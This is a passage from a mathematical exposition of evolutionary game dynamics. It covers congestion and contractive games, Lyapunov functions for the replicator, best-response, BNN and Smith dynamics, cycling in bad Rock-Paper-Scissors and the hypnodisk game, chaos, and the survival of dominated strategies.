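Suppose the delays on two roads, in units of ten minutes, are $1 + 2x$ on the first and $2 + (1-x)$ on the second, where $x$ is the share of drivers on the first. The delays are equal when $x = 2/3$, and both trips then take 23 minutes and 20 seconds. The potential of a congestion game is minus the sum, over the links, of the area under each delay curve up to the current traffic:

$$f(x) = -\int_0^x (1+2z)\,dz - \int_0^{1-x} (2+z)\,dz = -2.5 + 2x - 1.5x^2.$$

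If 20% of drivers start on the first road, their trip takes 14 minutes, the other drivers' trip takes 28 minutes, and the potential is −2.16. As drivers switch, the potential rises to its maximum of −1.83 at $x = 2/3$. The protocol affects only the speed. At the start, the potential rises at a rate of 0.31 under the replicator dynamic and 1.57 under the Smith dynamic. The replicator dynamic is slower because its agents imitate others and rarely see anyone on the first road.

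Drivers increase the potential without intending to, but the potential is not the average travel time. The average time is $3 - 3x + 3x^2$, which is lowest at $x = 1/2$. An even split would average 22.5 minutes, against 23.3 at equilibrium, but it would not last. The first road would take 20 minutes and the second 25, so drivers would switch to the first, considering the time they save but not the delay they cause for drivers already on it.

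Roughgarden and Tardos proved that when the delay on every road is a nonnegative constant plus a nonnegative multiple of its traffic, average travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible average. For the roads above, the ratio is 1.04. The ratio reaches 4/3 when one road always takes an hour and the other takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of drivers use it. At equilibrium everyone takes the second road and spends an hour on it, while an even split would give the lowest average, 45 minutes.

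A planner can remove the gap with tolls. Sandholm considers a toll equal to the total delay that one more driver imposes on the others, which here is $2x$ on the first road and $1-x$ on the second, in units of ten minutes. The two roads then cost drivers the same at an even split, where the first takes 20 minutes plus a toll worth 10, and the second takes 25 plus a toll worth 5. Charging for externalities turns any population game with smooth payoffs into a potential game whose potential is the original average payoff. The planner doesn't need to know how drivers revise, because every protocol with positive correlation raises that average.

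Payoffs may also depend on the past, as when a toll rises while congestion is growing. *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (Jeng and Martins, 2026) studies payoffs with memory that satisfy an inequality called counterclockwise dissipativity. Among games without memory, only potential games satisfy it. Earlier work had shown that every protocol with positive correlation and Nash stationarity leads to Nash equilibrium under such payoffs, but gave no Lyapunov function. Jeng and Martins construct a single one for all these protocols. In their toll example, it is the sum of two terms, which measure how far the potential is below its maximum and how far the current state is from a smoothed average of past states. Because this sum never rises, it also limits how far traffic can stray on the way to equilibrium, which a convergence theorem alone does not.

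### Contractive games

A game of Rock-Paper-Scissors has no potential, and neither does a road network in which cars on a main road delay those on a side road more than the reverse. A broader condition covers many such games. A population game is contractive if, for all states $x$ and $y$,

$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i)\big(F_i(y) - F_i(x)\big) \le 0,$$

and strictly contractive if the sum is negative whenever $x$ and $y$ differ. The condition says that switching is self-defeating: the strategies that agents join never gain more from the switch than the strategies they leave. In Hawk-Dove, when 1% of the population switches from Dove to Hawk, the payoff to Hawks falls by 0.03 and the payoff to Doves by only 0.01, so the game is contractive. In Coordination, when 1% switches to strategy 2, its payoff rises by 0.02 and the payoff to strategy 1 falls by 0.01. Each switch then makes the next one more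 attractive, and the game is not contractive.

All zero-sum games are contractive, but never strictly, because the sum above is always zero. Potential games are contractive when the potential is concave. Small changes in payoffs preserve strict contractiveness but usually break the equalities that define a potential, which is why transport researchers turned to contractive games for networks in which routes affect each other unequally. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009) also show in *Stable Games and their Dynamics* that a game between separate populations, in which nobody's payoff depends on their own population, can be contractive only if the sum is always zero, as in Matching Pennies between two populations.

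A short argument shows why equilibrium attracts play in these games. Let $x^*$ be a Nash equilibrium. At $x^*$ no other mix of strategies earns more, so $\sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)F_i(x^*) \le 0$ for every state $x$. Adding the contractive inequality for $x$ and $x^*$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i^* F_i(x) \ge \sum_i x_i F_i(x).$$

In a contractive game, a small group playing the equilibrium mix $x^*$ would earn at least the population's average payoff at every state. If the game is strictly contractive, the group would earn more than the average at every state except $x^*$, and $x^*$ is the only equilibrium. But individual agents don't choose mixes, and their separate switches need not move the population towards $x^*$.

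There is no known counterpart here to the potential, a Lyapunov function that comes from the payoffs alone and works for every protocol with positive correlation. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore build a separate Lyapunov function for each dynamic. In the table, $\hat F_i = F_i - \bar F$ is the payoff of strategy $i$ minus the population average. The last column gives each function's value in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors at 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors. All five functions are zero at equilibrium, which for logit means the logit equilibrium.

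| Dynamic | Lyapunov function | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | $\sum_i x_i^* \ln(x_i^*/x_i)$ | Distance from the equilibrium $x^*$ | 0.070 |
| Best response | $\max_i \hat F_i$ | Best payoff minus average payoff | 0.300 |
| Logit, noise 0.5 | $\eta \ln \sum_i e^{\hat F_i/\eta} + \eta \sum_i x_i \ln x_i$ | The same gap, with the bonus that noise gives rare strategies | 0.084 |
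| BNN | $\tfrac12 \sum_i [\hat F_i]_+^2$ | Squared above-average payoffs | 0.045 |
| Smith | $\tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} x_i [F_j - F_i]_+^2$ | Squared gains available to agents | 0.066 |

Apart from the replicator's, these functions measure how much agents could still gain by switching, and they fall to zero as the opportunities disappear. For BNN, differentiating the function in the table along a path gives

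$$\sum_{i,j} \dot x_i \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}\dot x_j \;-\; \Big(\sum_j [\hat F_j]_+\Big)\sum_i F_i \dot x_i.$$

The first term is the effect of the switches on payoffs, weighted by the net flow of agents into each strategy, and it can't be positive in a contractive game. The second term subtracts a positive amount, by positive correlation, unless the state is at rest. The function therefore falls until the population reaches an equilibrium. Under best response, the gap between the best and the average payoff shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}$. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors it shrinks at exactly that rate, from 0.3 to 0.015 after three units of time.

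These proofs cover all contractive games, including those where the sum in the definition is always zero. The replicator result covers only strictly contractive games, and only paths that start with some agents playing each strategy used in the equilibrium.

### Why positive correlation is not enough

In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, the payoff vector is perpendicular to the line from the population's current state to the equilibrium. Positive correlation allows the population to move in any direction within 90 degrees of the payoff vector, and half of those directions lead away from the equilibrium.

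Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a protocol that uses this freedom. Its agents follow the BNN rule, except that they almost ignore a strategy when the strategy it beats has an above-average payoff. Suppose 20% of agents use Rock, 30% Paper and 50% Scissors. The payoffs are then 0.2 for Rock, −0.3 for Paper and 0.1 for Scissors. BNN agents would choose Rock over Scissors by two to one. Under the altered rule, with its parameter set at 0.05, agents choose Scissors over Rock by 200 to one, because Rock beats Scissors and Scissors has an above-average payoff. Scissors is already the most common strategy, so the population moves away from equilibrium. Agents still switch to strategies with above-average payoffs, and the rule satisfies both positive correlation and Nash stationarity, but from many starting points play settles into a limit cycle.

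*Integrability* excludes such behaviour. It requires the rates at which agents choose the strategies to be the partial derivatives of a single function of the excess payoffs. This holds, for instance, if the rate for each strategy depends only on that strategy's own excess payoff, as under BNN. Best response and logit satisfy it too. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, integrability makes the population deviate inwards from the direction of payoffs on average over a circle around the equilibrium. For protocols based on excess payoffs, integrability and positive correlation together give global convergence in every contractive game with smooth payoffs.

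Pairwise comparison needs a different restriction, *impartiality*. The rate of switching from $i$ to $j$ may depend on the gain and on $j$, but not otherwise on $i$. Smith's rule meets this condition because its switching rate equals the gain. Without impartiality, users of a good strategy may switch to a slightly better one faster than users of a bad strategy do, so good strategies can lose users faster than bad ones. *Population Games With Erlang Clocks* (2022) notes that pairwise comparison without impartiality may not converge even in strictly contractive games. Real customers could easily violate the condition, for example if the best telephone company offers the shortest contracts.

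Zusai's *Gains in evolutionary dynamics* (2018) replaces these separate constructions with a single formula for a Lyapunov function that covers a wide range of dynamics he regards as economically reasonable. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) takes this to suggest that stability in contractive games also holds when agents differ, although Zusai's proof allows only finitely many groups. The single formula simplifies the proofs, but the altered BNN rule shows that the protocol must still satisfy some restriction beyond positive correlation.

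### Imitators in Rock-Paper-Scissors

The replicator dynamic is simple enough to work out in full. Its Lyapunov function in the table is $H(x) = \sum_i x_i^* \ln(x_i^*/x_i)$. Since each share grows at the percentage rate $F_i - \bar F$,

$$\dot H = -\sum_i x_i^* \frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = -\sum_i x_i^*(F_i - \bar F) = -\Big(\sum_i x_i^* F_i - \bar F\Big).$$

The distance falls at a rate equal to the payoff advantage of the equilibrium mix over the population. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with win $w$ and loss $l$, the three payoffs add up to $w - l$, so the equilibrium mix earns $(w-l)/3$. The population average is $(w-l)(x_Rx_P + x_Px_S + x_Sx_R)$. After some algebra,

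$$\dot H = \frac{l - w}{2}\sum_i \big(x_i - \tfrac13\big)^2.$$

Away from equilibrium, $\dot H$ has the same sign as $l - w$. If a win gains more than a loss takes away ($w > l$), the distance falls and the population spirals in. With $w = 2$ and $l = 1$, each circuit near the equilibrium takes about 7.3 units of time and removes about 70% of the remaining distance. With $w = 1.1$, each takes about 10.4 units and removes 16%. If $w = l$, the distance never changes. A population that starts at 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors then keeps circling through states where the product of the three shares is 0.03, compared with 0.037 at equilibrium. If $l > w$, the population spirals out towards the edge, where almost everyone plays the same strategy at any given time.

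The result depends heavily on the linear form of the replicator dynamic. Hofbauer and Sandholm remarked that it did not seem robust to changes in the protocol, and in 2015 Sandholm described global convergence under other imitative dynamics in contractive games as an open question. No theorem can establish convergence for all of these dynamics, as a calculation in Rock-Paper-Scissors with $w = 2$ and $l = 1$ shows. In this calculation, dissatisfied agents copy someone at random, as in one derivation of the replicator dynamic, but at the rate $e^{-F_i}$ instead of a rate that decreases linearly with the payoff. Sandholm's list of imitative protocols allows this rate because it allows any rate that falls as the payoff rises.

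When nearly everyone uses Rock, the payoffs are 0 for Rock, 2 for Paper and −1 for Scissors, so agents drop these strategies at rates of 1, 0.14 and 2.72. Paper's share therefore grows at a rate of 0.86 while that of Scissors shrinks at 1.72, and by the time Paper has grown a hundredfold, Scissors has shrunk almost ten-thousandfold. When Paper takes over, Scissors must recover from a much lower level, and in the meantime Rock nearly vanishes. Every turn brings the population closer to the edge. Under the replicator dynamic, with the same payoffs, Paper grows at 2 and Scissors shrinks at 1, and paths turn inwards. The dissatisfied imitators react more strongly to a loss of 1 than to a gain of 2, so for them the game resembles one in which losses outweigh wins. They do converge if they start near equilibrium, because the rate at which they drop a strategy is almost linear in its payoff over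 a small range of payoffs.

Which imitative dynamics converge globally therefore remains an open question, and the answers so far cover special families. *Riemannian game dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2016) considers dynamics in which the population balances the gain from moving against a cost of moving that depends on the current state. For a large subclass that includes the replicator dynamic, it uses a generalized version of $H$ to prove convergence in all strictly contractive games.

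Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma (2025), in *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games*, prove convergence in strictly contractive games for all dynamics with finite regret. Regret is how much more the population would have earned by using a fixed mix throughout, and a dynamic has finite regret if this amount stays below a constant whatever payoffs arrive. For the replicator dynamic, the regret against $x^*$ up to time $T$ is $H$ at the start minus $H$ at $T$, so it never exceeds the starting value of $H$. In a strictly contractive game, the equilibrium mix earns more than the population whenever the population is away from equilibrium. If the population stayed away, its regret would grow without limit, which finite regret rules out. Their simulations show that several common evolutionary dynamics lack finite regret.

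Imitators still do not converge in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. In a simulation in *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (2020), imitators with an S-shaped response to payoff differences also oscillate in that game. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) obtains convergence by changing the rule. One can read the replicator dynamic as describing agents who add up each strategy's past payoffs and choose by logit on the totals. The paper adds to each total a filtered signal that gives recent payoffs extra weight, which makes the equilibrium locally stable even in the standard game. It proves global convergence only for strictly contractive random matching with a symmetric payoff matrix. These are potential games with a concave potential, where the ordinary replicator dynamic already converges.

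### Strict equilibria and evolutionarily stable states

Most games are neither potential games nor contractive, but some equilibria attract nearby paths regardless of payoffs elsewhere in the game. The simplest are strict equilibria, in which everyone uses one strategy $k$ and any other strategy would earn a strictly lower payoff. The Lyapunov function is $k$'s payoff minus the average payoff of the population's current mix of strategies, with both payoffs evaluated when everyone uses $k$. Sandholm shows that this function decreases near the equilibrium under any dynamic whose growth rates and payoffs have a correlation bounded away from zero near the equilibrium. These dynamics include the usual imitative, excess payoff and pairwise comparison dynamics.

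An equilibrium can be locally stable even if the population returns to it only from very nearby states. Suppose that in Coordination two users of strategy 2 who meet get 100 each instead of 2. Everyone using strategy 1 is still a strict equilibrium, and still asymptotically stable. But strategy 2 has the higher payoff as soon as 1% of agents use it, so a very small disturbance is enough to make the population leave the equilibrium permanently.

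An *evolutionarily stable state* (ESS) can also contain several strategies. The state $x^*$ is an ESS if, at every other state $x$ close to it, the mix $x^*$ earns more than the population average:

$$\sum_i x_i^* F_i(x) > \sum_i x_i F_i(x).$$

Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) in 1973 for a population whose members all use the same mixed strategy and resist invasion by mutants. In Hawk-Dove, when a share $h$ of the population are Hawks, the half-and-half mix earns $2(\tfrac12 - h)^2$ more than the average, so it is an ESS and satisfies the inequality at every other state. The single equilibrium of a strictly contractive game always does too. In other games, an ESS need only satisfy the inequality at nearby states, and the argument with $H$ then proves that it is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic.

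For the other dynamics, Sandholm adds two conditions: unused strategies must have strictly lower payoffs than those in use, and the inequality must already hold in a linear approximation of the payoffs. A state that meets both is called a *regular* ESS and is asymptotically stable under typical imitative dynamics, best response, BNN and Smith. Under logit, the population settles at a nearby rest point if the noise is small. These conditions do not guarantee global convergence. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example with dissatisfied imitators, the equal split is a regular ESS and attracts paths that start close to it, but paths that start near the edge never reach it.

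Many games have no ESS, including standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the equal mix earns exactly the average everywhere. The condition is also sufficient rather than necessary. Consider random matching with the payoff matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 6 & -4 \\ -3 & 0 & 5 \\ -1 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The equal mix gives every strategy a payoff of 2/3 and attracts nearby paths of the replicator dynamic. It is not an ESS, because it earns less than the population average when a few agents move from strategy 3 to strategy 1. Its stability comes from the way the paths turn, so it might not be stable under a different dynamic.

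### Ordered strategies and dominated strategies

In a *supermodular* game, the strategies have a natural order, and the advantage of each strategy over the one below it grows when other agents move up. For example, traders may choose how hard to search for partners, and extra effort is more worthwhile when others search harder. Such a game always has a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and in each of them everyone uses the same strategy. If everyone starts at the lowest strategy and repeatedly switches to the lowest best response, they reach the lowest equilibrium in no more steps than there are strategies.

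Sandholm reports a theorem he proved with Josef Hofbauer about these games. If agents choose the best strategy after adding a random disturbance to each payoff, as logit agents do, the population converges from almost every starting state to a rest point of the noisy dynamic. The proof tracks the share of agents playing above each level. An increase in any of these shares makes all the others grow faster, and almost all paths of such a system converge. The proof does not use positive correlation, but it requires a smooth dynamic, so the theorem does not cover exact best response. Convergence results for exact best response need extra assumptions about the game.

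A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy pays more at every population state. Under imitation, strategies with higher payoffs have higher percentage growth rates. If strategy $j$ dominates strategy $i$, the ratio $x_i/x_j$ therefore falls at a percentage rate that stays above some positive constant, and strategy $i$ dies out, provided both were in use at the start. Under best response, nobody chooses a dominated strategy, so its share shrinks as $e^{-t}$ from any start. Once a dominated strategy is negligible, another may be dominated in the game that remains, and that one dies out too. If only one strategy survives this process, the population converges to the state in which everyone uses it.

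A dominated strategy may become common before it is eliminated. Sandholm gives a game in which strategy 1 always has a payoff of 1, strategy 2 always has a payoff of 2, and strategy 3 has a payoff of four times the share of agents using strategy 2. Suppose that 99% of agents use strategy 3, 1% use strategy 1 and one in a million uses strategy 2. The payoff to strategy 3 is then close to zero, so under the replicator dynamic agents leave it for strategy 1, the better of the two common strategies. Strategy 1 is dominated by strategy 2, but it grows from 1% to about 80% before strategy 2 overtakes it.

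Whether dominated strategies are eliminated also depends on the protocol. The imitation result assumes that strategies with higher payoffs have higher percentage growth rates. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows that dominated strategies can survive under imitation rules that break this assumption, for instance by giving rare strategies an advantage. BNN and Smith agents can keep using dominated strategies in games where play cycles. When their play converges to a Nash equilibrium, as in potential and contractive games, dominated strategies disappear because no one uses them at equilibrium.

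## Games in which play cycles, becomes chaotic or keeps dominated strategies

In bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, the replicator, best response, BNN and Smith dynamics all fail to reach the equilibrium. Logit agents reach it only if they make many mistakes. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −2, they settle at the equal split when the noise level is above about 0.17 and circle it when the noise is lower. The replicator and best response dynamics behave very differently away from equilibrium.

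### Bad Rock-Paper-Scissors

Suppose that in Rock–Paper–Scissors a win gives a payoff of 1 and a loss gives −2. Under the replicator dynamic, a population that starts near the equal split takes about 7.3 units of time to circle the equilibrium, and its distance from the equilibrium more than triples with each circuit. Before long, nearly everyone uses the same strategy at any given moment. While that strategy is Rock, Paper's share grows at a rate of 1 and Scissors' share shrinks at a rate of 2. If the Rock phase lasts $T$ units, Scissors' share shrinks by a factor of $e^{2T}$. Once Paper has taken over, Scissors' share grows at a rate of only 1, so it needs $2T$ units to recover. The Paper phase therefore lasts twice as long as the Rock phase, and each later phase lasts twice as long as the one before it.

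Because each phase lasts about twice as long as the one before, even the time average never settles. At the end of a late Rock phase, that phase accounts for about half of the total time, the Scissors phase before it for a quarter, and the Paper phase before that for an eighth. Adding up all the phases gives an average of 4/7 Rock, 1/7 Paper and 2/7 Scissors. One phase later, the average is 2/7 Rock, 4/7 Paper and 1/7 Scissors.

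A finite population can't follow this path for long. During a Rock phase of seven time units, the share of Scissors players shrinks by a factor of about a million, so a population of a million imitators will probably lose its last Scissors player. Paper then takes over permanently, because imitators can only copy strategies in use and nobody still plays the one that beats Paper.

Under best response, the population heads straight for the state where everyone uses the currently best strategy. Since a tie pays zero, the payoff to that strategy shrinks towards zero on the way, in proportion to $e^{-t}$. At the equilibrium all three payoffs are −1/3. Any population that starts elsewhere ends up circling the states where the best payoff is exactly zero, which form a triangle with corners

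$$\left(\tfrac47, \tfrac17, \tfrac27\right), \quad \left(\tfrac27, \tfrac47, \tfrac17\right), \quad \left(\tfrac17, \tfrac27, \tfrac47\right).$$

At the first corner, Rock and Paper have equal payoffs. The population then moves towards Paper until it reaches the second corner, where Scissors and Paper have equal payoffs. It takes $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, units of time to travel each side.

The *Shapley triangle* is named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1964 found a game in which players who best respond to the average of their opponents' past choices cycle forever. Its corners are the states that the time average of the replicator dynamic visits. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, proved that the two sets of states coincide in Rock-Paper-Scissors, Shapley's own game and a three-player game of pennies.

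Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2007), in *Time Average Replicator and Best Reply Dynamics*, explain most of this coincidence. The replicator state at time $t$ is what logit agents would choose if they looked at the average of all past payoffs and had a noise level of $1/t$. As time passes the noise disappears, so the state becomes almost a best response to the average state $X$. The average therefore obeys approximately

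$$\dot X = \frac{1}{t}\,(b - X), \qquad b \text{ a best response to } X,$$

which is the best response dynamic slowed down in proportion to the time elapsed. If the wins and losses in Rock-Paper-Scissors differ from pair to pair, the outcome depends on their products. When the product of the three wins is at least as large as the product of the three losses, the time average of the replicator dynamic converges to the Nash equilibrium. Otherwise it follows a Shapley triangle from almost every start.

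Agents in bad Rock-Paper-Scissors earn more on average away from equilibrium than at it. The two players' payoffs sum to −1 when their strategies differ, and both get 0 when they tie. Ties are rarest at the equilibrium, where the population's average payoff is −1/3. The average is about −0.31 over a circuit of the Shapley triangle and close to zero when imitators nearly all play the same strategy.

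### When the average of a cycle differs from equilibrium

Every circuit of the Shapley triangle takes the same time, so the time average converges even though play does not. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, named this average the *TASP*, for "time average of the Shapley polygon", because the loop can have more than three sides in games with more strategies. In their model, players best respond to their beliefs about others' choices and give recent rounds more weight than older ones. Beliefs then follow the best response dynamic in small steps, and average play ends up close to the TASP. If players weigh all past rounds equally, each new round changes their beliefs less than the last, the circuits get longer, and the average never settles.

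The TASP follows from the equation $\dot x = b - x$. Over a complete circuit the state returns to where it began, so the integral of $\dot x$ is zero and the average of $x$ equals the average of $b$. A strategy's share in the TASP is therefore the fraction of time it is the best response. Nash equilibrium instead requires equal payoffs for all strategies in use. The replicator dynamic equalizes average payoffs in the long run if all shares stay well above zero. The best response dynamic does not guarantee this, because a revising agent considers only which strategy is best at that moment.

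When all wins pay the same and all losses are the same size, each strategy is best for a third of the time and the TASP is the equal split, which is also the Nash equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues consider a version where each win pays 1, Paper loses 2 to Scissors, and the other two strategies lose 3 when beaten. Its Nash equilibrium is 28% Rock, 31% Paper and 41% Scissors, and its TASP is 29%, 34% and 37%. The TASP isn't an equilibrium, because the three strategies earn different payoffs there (about −0.66, −0.44 and −0.52), but an experimenter who looked only at average choices could easily mistake it for one.

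Adding a fourth strategy, which Benaïm and colleagues call Dumb, makes the difference very large. A win earns 1 and a loss earns −3. Dumb earns −0.1 against each of the other strategies and 0 against itself, while the other three earn 0.1 against it. In the only Nash equilibrium, 85% of agents use Dumb and 5% use each of the others. Under best response, the population moves away from this equilibrium from almost every starting point near it, and Dumb dies out. Play then cycles around the Shapley triangle of the other three strategies, so the TASP puts one third on each of them and nothing on Dumb.

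An agent who always used Dumb would earn −0.1, while the population on the triangle earns about −0.56 on average. But the best of the other strategies always pays 0 on the triangle, so no revising agent ever chooses Dumb. To choose it, agents would have to foresee that the strategy that pays best now will soon do badly, which myopic agents don't do. In this game, unlike in bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, the cycle is much worse for agents than the equilibrium, where everyone earns −0.015.

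The two predictions differ so much that they are easy to test on average play alone. Experimenters have since tested the TASP in the laboratory, for example in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*.

### The hypnodisk game

Some protocols that satisfy positive correlation converge to equilibrium in bad Rock-Paper-Scissors. With a win of 1 and a loss of 2, the payoff direction near the equilibrium is only about 11 degrees outwards from the tangent to a circle around it. A protocol with a slight inward bias can therefore satisfy positive correlation and still lead to equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010) constructed the *hypnodisk* game in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics* because they wanted a single game in which all reasonable protocols cycle.

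The hypnodisk game has three strategies and one Nash equilibrium, the equal split $x^*$. Its payoffs depend on the distance from $x^*$, and the payoff rule changes at two circles centered on $x^*$, with radii $r < R$.

- Inside the small circle, each strategy pays its own share, $F_i = x_i$. This is a coordination game, whose potential $\tfrac12\sum_i x_i^2$ increases with the distance from $x^*$.
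- Outside the large circle, the incentives are reversed, as if $F_i = -x_i$. Agents want to be where others are not, and the potential decreases with the distance from $x^*$.
- In the ring between the circles, the direction of the incentives turns gradually from outwards to inwards.

A single formula covers all three regions:

$$H_i(x) = \cos\theta\,\big(x_i - \tfrac13\big) + \frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt3}\,\big(x_{i+1} - x_{i+2}\big) + \tfrac13,$$

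where the strategies are numbered in a circle, so that 1 follows 3. The angle $\theta$ is 0 up to the small circle, rises in proportion to the distance across the ring, and is 180 degrees from the large circle on. Halfway across the ring it is 90 degrees. The first term then vanishes and the game is standard Rock-Paper-Scissors on a smaller scale.

Under any continuous dynamic with positive correlation and Nash stationarity, the population ends up in the ring unless it starts exactly at $x^*$. Positive correlation makes the potential rise, so a population inside the small circle moves outwards and one outside the large circle moves inwards. Once in the ring, the population can't leave. The ring contains no Nash equilibrium, so by Nash stationarity the population can't come to rest there either.

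With three strategies the state moves in a plane. By the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, a path in the plane that stays in a bounded region without rest points approaches a closed loop, so every path except the one that stays at $x^*$ approaches a limit cycle. The replicator dynamic lacks Nash stationarity, but it also cycles if all three strategies are in use at the start, because its rest points that are not Nash equilibria lie on the edges, outside the ring.

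The loop can be far from equilibrium. The radii can take any value up to about 0.41, at which the large circle touches the edges of the state space. If the small circle has a radius of 0.3, the population always stays at least as far from the equal split as the state (0.58, 0.21, 0.21).

The hypnodisk game is artificial, and its payoffs, unlike those from random matching, are not linear in the strategies' shares. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that payoffs in road traffic aren't linear either. They also discuss a random matching game by Hofbauer and Swinkels with four strategies in a circle. Each strategy loses 1 to the opposite strategy and gains a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the one before it. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, the game would have a potential, which is highest when the population uses only one strategy or two neighbouring ones. With a small positive $\varepsilon$, the only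 equilibrium is the equal split, but most paths still lead close to those states, where the next strategy in the circle always has a slightly higher payoff. How small $\varepsilon$ must be depends on the protocol, whereas one hypnodisk game works for all protocols.

### Mismatching pennies

Cycles also arise when several populations interact and each has only two strategies. In Mismatching Pennies, which Jordan introduced in 1993, three players each choose Heads or Tails. Each player earns 1 for choosing a different side from one particular opponent (player 1 from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1) and 0 otherwise.

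Three players in a ring each choose Heads or Tails, and each wants to differ from the next player. With only two sides, they can't all succeed, so whatever they choose, at least one player wants to switch. Starting from Heads, Tails, Heads, player 3 matches player 1 and switches to Tails. Player 2 now matches player 3 and switches to Heads, which makes player 1 switch to Tails. After three more switches the players are back where they began. In the only Nash equilibrium, every player chooses each side with probability one half.

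Sandholm describes three large populations whose agents play this game in random triples. Under the replicator dynamic, almost every path approaches the loop of six switches, with nearly everyone in each population choosing the same side. Under best response, almost every path approaches a six-sided Shapley polygon, on which the share of Heads in each population swings between 19% and 81%. The exceptions include paths on which all three populations always have the same share of Heads, and these lead to the equilibrium. Any small difference between the populations grows, so real populations would not stay on such a path.

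### Chaos

In continuous time, a single population with three strategies can't behave chaotically, because its state moves in a plane and paths in a plane can't cross. Chaos requires at least four strategies or several populations, although two strategies are enough if many agents switch at the same time. Sandholm gives an example with four strategies, based on work by Arneodo, Coullet and Tresser in 1980 and Skyrms in 1992. Agents meet at random, and the expected payoffs are

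$$\begin{aligned} F_1 &= 22x_4 - 12x_2, & F_2 &= 20x_1 - 10x_4, \\ F_3 &= 35x_4 - 21x_1 - 4x_2, & F_4 &= 10x_1 - 2x_2 + 2x_3. \end{aligned}$$

The coefficients in each payoff add up to 10, so all strategies earn 2.5 when each has a quarter of the population. This is the only equilibrium with all four strategies in use. Under the replicator dynamic, a population that starts very close to it, at (0.24, 0.26, 0.25, 0.25), spirals outwards, and its distance from equilibrium at first roughly triples with each turn. Further out, the path bends back. On each circuit the share of strategy 3 falls close to zero and then recovers. It peaks above 60% on some circuits, below 40% on others and in between on the rest. A rough record of the previous circuits is of little help in predicting the next one.

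Chaotic play is hard to forecast because of *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*. Two paths that start close together move apart at an exponential rate until they are unrelated. Suppose the gap grows tenfold every ten units of time. To forecast the share of agents using each strategy to within 0.1 for 30 units, we need to know the starting shares to within 0.0001. Each further ten units of forecast requires one more decimal place.

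The agents' individual choices also limit forecasts of a real population, because they add random fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt N$. Even if we knew the initial state exactly, the mean dynamic in this example would describe a population of 100 million agents for about 30 units of time, and a population would need 100 trillion agents for the mean dynamic to describe it for 60 units. Kurtz's theorem still holds, because it lets us fix the time span first and then choose a large enough population, but in a chaotic game the required size grows exponentially with the span.

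Long-run averages remain predictable, as they do for regular cycles. If no share gets arbitrarily close to zero in the example, each strategy averages a quarter of the population over time, but we can't predict which strategy will be most common at a particular distant time.

### Building a dominated strategy that survives

Under a dynamic with Nash stationarity, strictly dominated strategies can survive only if play never settles, because nobody uses them at an equilibrium. Berger and Hofbauer found the first example of such survival, under the BNN dynamic, and Hofbauer and Sandholm extended it to Smith's rule and many others. The construction starts with bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, again with a win of 1 and a loss of 2, and adds a fourth strategy in two steps.

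The first step adds Twin, an exact copy of Scissors. It beats Paper, loses to Rock and ties with Scissors and itself. Under the Smith dynamic, agents switch to Scissors and to Twin at the same rate, because both pay the same, but the more common of the two has more users who can leave. If the users of each leave at the rate $q$, then

$$\dot x_S - \dot x_T = -q\,(x_S - x_T).$$

The gap between the shares of Scissors and Twin never grows, and it shrinks whenever some other strategy has a higher payoff. Play approaches a limit cycle on which the two shares are always equal and each repeatedly exceeds one sixth of the population.

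The second step subtracts a handicap $d$ from Twin's payoff at every state, so that Scissors strictly dominates Twin. If $d$ is small, the mean dynamic changes little, so the limit cycle moves only slightly. Twin's share falls a little but stays well above zero.

Suppose the handicap is 0.3, so Twin always earns 0.3 less than Scissors, and the population is 20% Rock, 60% Paper, 10% Scissors and 10% Twin. The payoffs are −1 for Rock, −0.2 for Paper, 0.2 for Scissors and −0.1 for Twin, so both Rock and Paper players gain by switching to Twin. Under the Smith dynamic, Twin gains users from Rock and Paper at a rate of 0.24 and loses users to Scissors at a rate of only 0.03. When Rock later becomes common, Twin loses users faster than Scissors does, but it gains users again the next time Paper is common.

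Hofbauer and Sandholm computed how large the handicap can be before Twin's share stops reaching a given level on each circuit:

| Twin's share recurrently reaches at least | Largest handicap, Smith | Largest handicap, BNN |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.22 |

These are large handicaps in a game whose payoffs range from −2 to 1. Twin does better under the Smith dynamic because agents compare its payoff with their own, and those with very low payoffs will switch to it. BNN agents compare its payoff with the population average, so nobody switches to Twin when its payoff is below that average.

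Agents who always choose an exact best response abandon Twin, since it is never the best strategy. Logit agents with very little noise behave almost like best responders, but they keep using Twin if its handicap is also very small. On the Shapley triangle the share of Scissors peaks at 4/7, and logit agents who can hardly tell Scissors from Twin split that share almost evenly between the two. Twin's share therefore repeatedly gets close to 2/7.

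### The general theorem

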